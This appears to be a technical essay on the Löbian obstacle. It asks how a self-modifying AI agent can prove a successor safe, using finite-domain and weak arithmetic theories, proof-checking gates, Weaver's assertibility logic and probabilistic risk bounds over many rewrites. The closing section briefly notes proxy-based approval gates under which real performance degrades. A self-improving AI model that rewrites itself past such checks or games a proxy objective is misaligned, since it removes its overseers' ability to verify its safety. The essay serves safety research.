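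A more expressive logic can sometimes define truth for a weaker one, and Leszek Kołodziejczyk applied this to questions about computational complexity. According to *Truth definitions in finite models* (2014), the difficulty of such a definition doesn't depend on the weaker logic's syntax, as long as an algorithm can recognise its sentences. The definition has to handle each sentence only in worlds large enough for analysing its syntax.

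Defining truth for one particular finite world *M* is easier. Raatikainen uses a theory called truncated arithmetic, in which any result that is too large becomes the largest number. The theory leaves the size of the world open and is undecidable, but adding an axiom that fixes the size makes it complete and decidable. Even without that axiom, the theory has a formula that is provable of a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in *M*.

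This does not bring back the liar paradox. Let *L* be a sentence that, for the natural numbers, is equivalent to "*L* is false in *M*". Then *L* is true of the natural numbers exactly when it is false in *M*, which is not a contradiction because these are two different models. The sentence d(*n*) refers to itself in a finite domain that is large enough to contain its code, so Raatikainen goes too far in inferring that genuine self-reference requires axioms of infinity. A finite domain does, however, lack room for codes of all its infinitely many true sentences.

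### Weakening the induction axioms

An agent that reasons in FA is in effect using bounded induction, which is still strong enough for Gödel's second theorem to apply. The theorem applies even to Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axioms and can't prove that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) cites Pudlák's 1985 result that no consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

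This is surprising, because Gödel's argument requires a theory that can prove facts about proofs, and Robinson arithmetic can prove very little. But it can define a cut, a collection of numbers that contains 0, contains *n* + 1 whenever it contains *n*, and contains every number below each of its members. Without induction, the theory may be unable to prove that the cut contains every number. We can choose a cut whose members obey stronger laws and restrict the argument to them. Cheng reports that Robinson arithmetic can interpret bounded induction in this way, even with some extra axioms about growth. Pudlák's result also covers the weaker claim that no number inside a given cut codes a proof of a contradiction.

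Gödel's second incompleteness theorem can be proved directly in the weak theory S₂¹, which Pudlák extends in his work on bounded consistency. Cheng considers the proof easier there than in PA, because S₂¹'s restrictions prevent inefficient choices. Designers who replace PA with one of these theories therefore lose many theorems and still don't get an agent that can prove its own theory consistent.

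Pudlák's result does not apply directly to FA, because FA has a number without a successor. However, Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed that bounded induction can't prove the consistency of Robinson arithmetic, even with an added axiom that all powers exist. By the equivalence above, FA can't prove it either. An agent that reasons in FA therefore can't rule out a contradiction in Robinson arithmetic's seven simple axioms, although no finite world contains the code of one.

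### Addition without multiplication

Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication. It is consistent, complete and decidable, although its domain is infinite. So an agent can use a theory with all three properties without assuming that its world is finite.

The theory is useful for reasoning about supplies and schedules. For example, it proves that packs of three and five batteries can make up any total of eight or more. The decision procedure has to eliminate quantifiers over infinitely many numbers, and Hibbard notes that it is much more complicated than listing cases.

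Hibbard also points out that the language can't multiply two variables. It can express 3 × *x* as *x* + *x* + *x*, but an agent can't use it to calculate distance from speed and time when both vary. The language also can't code proofs as numbers in the usual way, so the agent can't formulate the question of whether another program will find a proof, and Gödel's and Löb's arguments don't apply.

Even when the size of a finite world is unknown, an algorithm can decide which sentences about addition hold in every truncation. For any such sentence φ, the claim "φ holds in the numbers up to *m*, for every *m*" is itself a sentence of Presburger arithmetic, because we can limit each quantifier in φ to *m*. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, so an algorithm can check the claim. Krynicki and colleagues use a similar translation for the sentences that hold in all sufficiently large truncations.

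The theory of multiplication without addition is also decidable for the infinite series of natural numbers, but Krynicki and Zdanowski prove in *Theories of Arithmetics in Finite Models* that it becomes undecidable in finite models, because we can use the cut-off to tell which numbers are larger. In a world whose numbers end at 100, 7 × 13 exists and 8 × 13 doesn't, so 7 must be smaller than 8. Once we can order the smaller numbers, we can also define addition for them, and then the halting argument applies again.

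### Willard's self-verifying theories

Dan Willard looked for theories that keep as much arithmetic as possible while proving a form of their own consistency. Each theory has an axiom stating that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to a theory usually makes it inconsistent, because Gödel's argument then produces a contradiction.

Willard avoids this by assuming less about which operations always have a result. His theories express addition and multiplication as relations, "*x* + *y* = *z*" and "*x* × *y* = *z*", and need not prove that a suitable *z* always exists. How much a theory can prove about its own consistency depends on these assumptions and on the kind of proof:

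| Operations assumed always to have a result | Proving its own consistency |
|---|---|
| None | Some theories can, for ordinary proofs |
| Successor | Natural theories can't, for ordinary proofs |
| Successor and addition | Some theories can, for tableau proofs |
| Successor, addition and multiplication | Natural theories can't, even for tableau proofs |

A tableau proof assumes that the sentence to be proved is false and breaks this assumption into simpler cases until each one ends in a contradiction. Unlike an ordinary proof, it can't use earlier theorems as lemmas.

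Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow quickly. Starting from 2, ten doublings give a number with 12 binary digits, while ten squarings give one with 1,025. If every product exists, a short proof can therefore show that enormous numbers exist, including numbers large enough to code much longer proofs. Roughly speaking, Gödel's argument depends on having numbers that large.

According to Willard, many of these theories prove every PA theorem of the form "all numbers have property *P*", where *P* can be checked mechanically, once we rewrite the theorem in terms of relations. Safety claims about all time steps can have this form, as with the reactor. But an agent using such a theory can't always prove that a product exists, so it may be unable to show that a grid with *x* rows and *y* columns has some total number of cells.

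The restriction to tableau proofs is also awkward. An agent that has proved *A* and "if *A*, then *B*" would normally conclude *B*, but the consistency axiom doesn't cover that inference. It covers *B* only if the agent finds a separate tableau proof of *B*, which may be much longer.

The theory also gives the agent no independent evidence that the theory is consistent, because it proves its consistency from an axiom that asserts it. Willard compares this to an instinctive faith and regards it as less than a full proof. The designers have to show from outside the theory that the axiom does not make the theory inconsistent, just as they have to show that a finite-domain theory has a model.

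*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) takes a different approach from Willard's. Raatikainen's truncated arithmetic proves a sentence that amounts to "these axioms have a finite model", but he warns against reading much into this, because the theory can't prove many basic facts about the formula that expresses it. Even a genuine proof of consistency would leave open whether the theory is sound.

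## Trusting a successor

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent builds its own successor. Hibbard briefly argues that in a universe with a limited number of states, a successor has finitely many states and follows a finite set of rules. Any statement about the successor and its environment therefore belongs to a finite-domain theory, and "such a statement cannot imply a contradiction".

Taken literally, the last step is wrong. "The agent never presses the button" is a statement about the agent with eight states, and that agent's theory proves the opposite. Hibbard presumably means that nothing the theory proves about a successor leads to a contradiction, which is true but not enough for the first agent.

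### What the first agent has to prove

Before building a successor, an agent has to prove that the successor will act safely in every situation it can get into. If there is a goal, the agent also has to prove that the successor's actions achieve it. In Hibbard's account of the obstacle, each agent has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still be unsound and prove that a dangerous action is safe.

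An agent can verify from its successor's source code that the successor acts only when it has a proof, at most *n* symbols long, that the action is safe. It is harder to prove that every action with such a proof is in fact safe. Logicians call this step from "provable" to "true" reflection.

If the finite-domain theory *F* from earlier has a domain large enough to code these proofs, the claim is about finitely many objects. *F* is complete, so it proves the claim if the claim is true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the claim covers only proofs of limited length. So Hibbard is right in principle that a finite-domain theory removes the obstacle.

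In practice, the agent also has to find a proof that fits its budget. It can check everything the successor will do, check a separate proof for each of the successor's actions, or prove once that the successor's proofs are trustworthy in general, which is the only option that requires reflection.

### Checking everything the successor will do

Suppose the agent with the door and the button plans to replace itself with a version whose memory counts from 0 to 7. The new version has 16 states, and 16 × 8 = 128 checks show that it presses the button within eight steps from any of them. The checks only follow transitions, so they would also work if the successor were a program that searches for proofs. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, and an agent with less memory than its successor can't store even one of the successor's states.

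Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, object that a successor would not be smarter than its predecessor if the predecessor could work out all its actions in advance. They contrast a military drone, which engineers might be able to prove obeys its rules of engagement, with an AI general that has to run a whole war.

This objection rules out predicting every action, but not proving that all the actions share some property. For example, we can prove, without knowing the exact number, that the counter that adds 2 will show an even number after a trillion steps.

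### The Steinhardt exchange

In late 2013, Jacob Steinhardt and Benja Fallenstein argued about whether such methods are enough, in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Steinhardt was then a graduate student at Stanford who had worked on program verification. Fallenstein signed as "Benja", but she mentioned a recent interview that identifies her, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013).

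Steinhardt doubted that Löb's theorem would matter for real AI systems. Programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no algorithm can decide such facts for all programs. An agent's task is even easier, because it can choose a successor that is simple to analyse. It can merge the states of the world into finitely many groups, as in the two-state abstraction of the counter. It then only has to reason about a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. This lets it decide, for example, whether the new program will eventually do better than the old one.

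He expected the objection that this would rule out most useful successors, and answered that the same techniques had been extremely successful on fairly complex systems. The agent could also accept any change that comes with a proof of its safety. It would then miss changes that are safe but not provably so, which he did not consider a great loss. He wanted to see a concrete case in which Löb's theorem causes trouble, since people manage to predict their own behaviour.

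Fallenstein replied that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability, and that MIRI's work starts from the requirement that every change come with a proof. Steinhardt's proposal seems safe to us because we assume that a change with a proof of safety is safe. An agent that builds a successor following this proposal has to make the same assumption, but Löb's theorem prevents it. The agent also can't avoid the assumption by analysing its successors in detail. The millionth program in a series will use design principles that the first cannot understand, because the much smarter 999,999th program designed it. The first program needs a general argument that every program in the series is safe because its predecessor builds only safe programs. Verification tools usually reason about details instead, such as a variable that decreases in every round of a loop until the loop ends. Fallenstein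 admitted that she could not describe a real self-rewriting AI that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe any real self-rewriting AI.

Steinhardt's case is strongest when most of the successor doesn't need analysing. Another participant imagined a robot that bakes cakes next to a red button that kills a puppy, with a safety module that vetoes any plan that might press the button. If the robot proposes to replace one sorting procedure with a faster one, the module only needs a proof that both give the same results. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) covers the general case, calling a self-modifying system static once its code may still change but the function it computes does not. A guarantee about what a program computes still holds after any such rewrite.

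Fallenstein's case is strongest when safety itself is hard to recognise. A simple component can check whether a number is even, but it can't so easily check whether a new kind of power station is safe. If only a long argument can show that the station is safe, the component has to evaluate long arguments, which makes it a proof checker. The agent then again has to ask whether it can trust what the checker accepts.

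Steinhardt and Fallenstein agreed that they differed on whether some form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, avoids Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt thought there probably was one, while Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely.

### Checking a proof for each action

An agent avoids the question of trust if it keeps control and checks every proof itself. Weaver suggests that the second agent should think but not act, which makes it a theorem-proving assistant. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. Fallenstein and Soares describe a suggester that works the same way. The checker reads a proof of *A* and concludes *A*, so it never has to infer that *A* is true from the fact that *A* is provable.

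Proof assistants, which are programs for writing formal proofs, already work like this. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, however it was found. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware project in which AI models wrote the proofs, the kernel of the Lean proof assistant checked them, and no human reviewed them. People only had to check that the kernel had accepted a proof and that the proved statement was the one they wanted. Lean covered the step from the specification to the design files. Later steps relied on other tools, because in August 2026 Lean had no general way to read Verilog, the language of the circuit descriptions. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker that runs inside an operating system and handles small programs that come with their own proofs.

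Checking takes time, however. At a billion symbols per second, a proof of 10¹² symbols takes about 17 minutes to check, which is too long for an agent that has to brake a car. The agent can also get better at finding proofs, but it can't replace the checker or the axioms it uses to judge them.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, has no such protected part. It may rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it proves that the rewrite leads to a higher expected reward than continuing to search. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this requirement a "proof-carrying gate". Each rewrite needs only one proof, but if the new code will also act on proofs, that proof must show that acting on them leads to good results, which again requires reflection.

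### The cost of general trust

Suppose an agent needs 10*n* symbols to prove that every safety claim with a proof of at most *n* symbols is true. If its own proofs are limited to 10¹² symbols, it can approve a successor limited to 10¹¹, which can approve one limited to 10¹⁰, and so on. The twelfth successor is limited to proofs of a single symbol. If useful proofs need at least a million symbols, the series ends after six successors.

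The factor of 10 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Symbols needed to certify proofs of up to *n* symbols | What happens to a budget of 10¹² |
|---|---|
| *n*/2 | It doubles with each successor |
| *n* + 1,000 | It lasts for about a billion successors |
| 2*n* | It lasts for about 40 successors |
| 10*n* | It lasts for 12 successors |
| *n*² | It falls to 10⁶, then 1,000, then 31 |
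| 63ⁿ | The first successor gets 6 symbols |

The last row describes an agent that has to go through all strings in an alphabet of 63 symbols, as it might if its axioms give arithmetic only as tables. The results on Con(*n*) rule out such growth for many theories with infinite domains, and plausibly for finite-domain theories with better axioms. But they don't determine the constant factor, so they don't distinguish 2*n* from 10*n*. The lower bounds are below *n*, so nobody has ruled out budgets that stay the same or even grow.

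Duclaux and colleagues proved an upper bound of *n*¹⁶ symbols for showing that a proof of *n* symbols exists, a task related to general trust. If general trust also took *n*¹⁶ symbols, a budget of 10¹² symbols would cover proofs of at most five symbols. General trust may take far fewer symbols than that.

### Handing trust down as axioms

The limit of 12 successors also assumes that every agent starts from the same axioms and must justify its trust from scratch. The designers could instead prepare numbered versions of the theory. Version 0 is *F*. Version 1 is *F* plus the axiom that every safety claim with a version 0 proof of at most *n* symbols is true. Version 2 has the same axiom about version 1, and so on. An agent using version 100 can then approve a successor using version 99 by citing a single axiom, and both can have the same budget *n*.

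This resembles the chain of theories built on ZFC, in which each successor's theory proves less than its predecessor's. But here all the versions prove the same sentences, because *F* is complete and the new axioms are true. Lower versions only need longer proofs for some of them. This is an advantage of finite-domain theories that Hibbard doesn't mention.

The designers can see from outside the theories that the new axioms are true. The axioms of *F* are true in its model, so everything version 0 proves is true. That makes the extra axiom of version 1 true, and the same reasoning applies to every later version. The series can be very long, since the version number 10¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred digits to write. It can't be endless, because the finite domain has to contain codes for all the proofs involved. If a single theory had axioms stating that every sentence for which it has a short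 proof is true, it would have a short proof of its own counterpart of d(*n*) and would be inconsistent.

The scheme covers changes to the successor's hardware and search methods, but not new axioms about the world. If a successor discovers that a valve sticks and changes its theory, its predecessor's axiom no longer applies. The predecessor would have had to certify how the successor learns, and Hibbard's learning agent can easily adopt a false model.

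### Provers that certify provers

According to *HOL in HOL* (2026), John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify two versions of its own kernel. He first left out the axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many objects, and proved the remaining kernel sound and consistent inside the full HOL Light. To verify the kernel with that axiom, he had to add an axiom to HOL Light postulating a very large universe. In both cases, the theory used for the proof was stronger than the theory being verified.

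*HOL in HOL* examines the logic that several proof assistants share. Without the axiom of infinity, this logic has finite models and is too weak to express arithmetic, so Gödel's second theorem does not apply. This supports Hibbard's view of finite domains. But the consistency proof takes place in Isabelle/HOL, whose logic includes the axiom of infinity, and the proof needs that axiom to describe the formulas and build the finite models. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) could similarly prove that every theorem of a given finite-domain theory is true in the theory's model. So PA, which Hibbard considers unnecessary, would be very useful for certifying a successor that reasons in a finite-domain theory, as he recommends.

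The stronger theory also needs justification. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) names Candle as a certified kernel for HOL Light, but explains that a kernel sometimes cannot be completely verified, because doing so requires facts that imply the consistency of the system used to verify it.

A more modest technique, computational reflection, avoids this problem. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* of MIRI's research explains that a programmer writes a proof procedure inside the logic and proves once that it is sound. The user can then accept its results without proving each one separately. This works for procedures that handle a limited class of statements, such as equations between sums, because the logic can define truth for such a class. Open Philanthropy also published MIRI's comment that useful reflection is "possible in practice",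 although its follow-up project had met "lots of practical snags".

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver changes the condition under which an agent may act. He extends PA with a predicate "assertible", which applies to sentences that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow an agent to infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but not *A* from "*A* is assertible".

Inferring a sentence from the claim that it is assertible would lead to a contradiction. Let *L* be the sentence "*L* is not assertible". If *L* is true, it is assertible by Weaver's axiom and not assertible by its own meaning, so *L* is false. If we could also infer *L* from "*L* is assertible", then *L* could not be assertible, since it is false. But *L* states exactly this, so *L* would also be true.

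The extended theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if a sentence licenses an action, so does the statement that the sentence is assertible. This lets the machine act when its assistant reports a proof of *A*, without reading the proof. The rule also handles cases where the machine knows that *A*(*n*) is provable for each *n* but cannot prove that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*, because the axioms imply that the general statement is assertible if each *A*(*n*) is.

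Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetic sentence assertible. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. If we start from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. So the designers still have to know that the original theory is sound. The agent also can't use the law "*A* or not *A*" for statements about assertibility, and it can never conclude that its goal will be achieved just because that statement is assertible.

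Delegation is harder because the successor acts on its own, so the first agent has to approve all its future decisions at once. Weaver lets the first agent act if it proves that the action makes success assertible κ₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that ...". The second agent has to prove this for κ₂ = κ₁ − 1, the third for κ₃ = κ₂ − 1, and so on forever. Each agent can approve its successor because its own standard has one more layer than the successor's, and all the agents use the same theory.

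No ordinary number can keep decreasing by one forever without going below zero, so these κs are nonstandard, like the largest number in an infinite model of FA. Weaver concedes that this is odd and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. If the designers plan for only 1,000 successors, they can start at 1,000 and count down with ordinary numbers.

### Belief without introspection

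*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) considers agents that have beliefs and knowledge instead of proofs. The usual logics of belief assume positive introspection, meaning that an agent that believes *A* also believes that it believes *A*. This corresponds to the derivability condition D3. Together with the counterparts of D1 and D2 and with self-referential sentences, it yields Löb's theorem for belief.

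These logics also assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent therefore believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because the condition is never met. By Löb's theorem it then believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the assumption.

Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection and proposes two weaker conditions, each defining a logic. The agent believes *A* only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know *A* in the first logic, and only if it doesn't know that it fails to know *A* in the second. He shows that Löb's theorem does not follow in either logic. Payor's lemma still does, because its proof uses only D1 and D2. This suggests that such agents could cooperate by Payor's rule, although Ahrenbach leaves open whether they would in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

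The drawback of Ahrenbach's logics is that an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. This is realistic for people, but a proof-based agent believes what it has proved, and D3 is a fact about proofs that designers can't remove. The logics therefore describe a different kind of agent, and they don't show how it would come to trust a successor. Without Löb's theorem, self-trust is no longer self-defeating, but the agent still needs some reason to think that its beliefs, or its successor's, are true.

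### Small risks over many successors

An agent that can't prove its successor safe might accept a small risk instead. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein considered an agent that rewrites itself billions of times, with a 99 per cent chance that every rewrite goes well. For one billion rewrites, a risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite is low enough. The interviewer had quoted Steinhardt's suggestion to use martingales, a statistical tool that can limit the total risk over very long periods even if every step involves chance. Fallenstein agreed that this allows slightly larger risks at some steps, but argued that most rewrites would still require extreme confidence. Experiments can't provide that confidence because nobody can test how a program will behave once it is far more powerful than any available computer. She therefore wanted formal proofs about how the program runs on ideal hardware,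 and probabilistic reasoning about the faults of real hardware.

An error chance of even one in 100 billion per rewrite is too high if the rewrites never stop, because after 100 billion of them the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies gates that approve or reject an endless series of changes, and sets two conditions. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, as they do if each is half the previous one. The probabilities of accepting a good change must have an infinite sum, so that improvement continues. The paper proves that some gates can't meet both conditions and constructs others that can. A proof checker with true axioms and perfect hardware never accepts an unsafe change, so it meets the first condition. But if its budget shrinks tenfold with each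 successor, it soon stops accepting good changes too and fails the second.

Current AI systems have much weaker guarantees. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that developers must recheck all earlier guarantees when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors. It also says that how safety requirements hold up over long series of updates is an open question. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited period.

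*The Self-Improvement Problem* describes another risk, unrelated to Löb's theorem. If a gate approves changes using a measurable substitute for the real objective, performance on the real objective can decline even though the agent never changes its goals. A gate that checks proofs has the same weakness if its formal definition of "safe" leaves something out.
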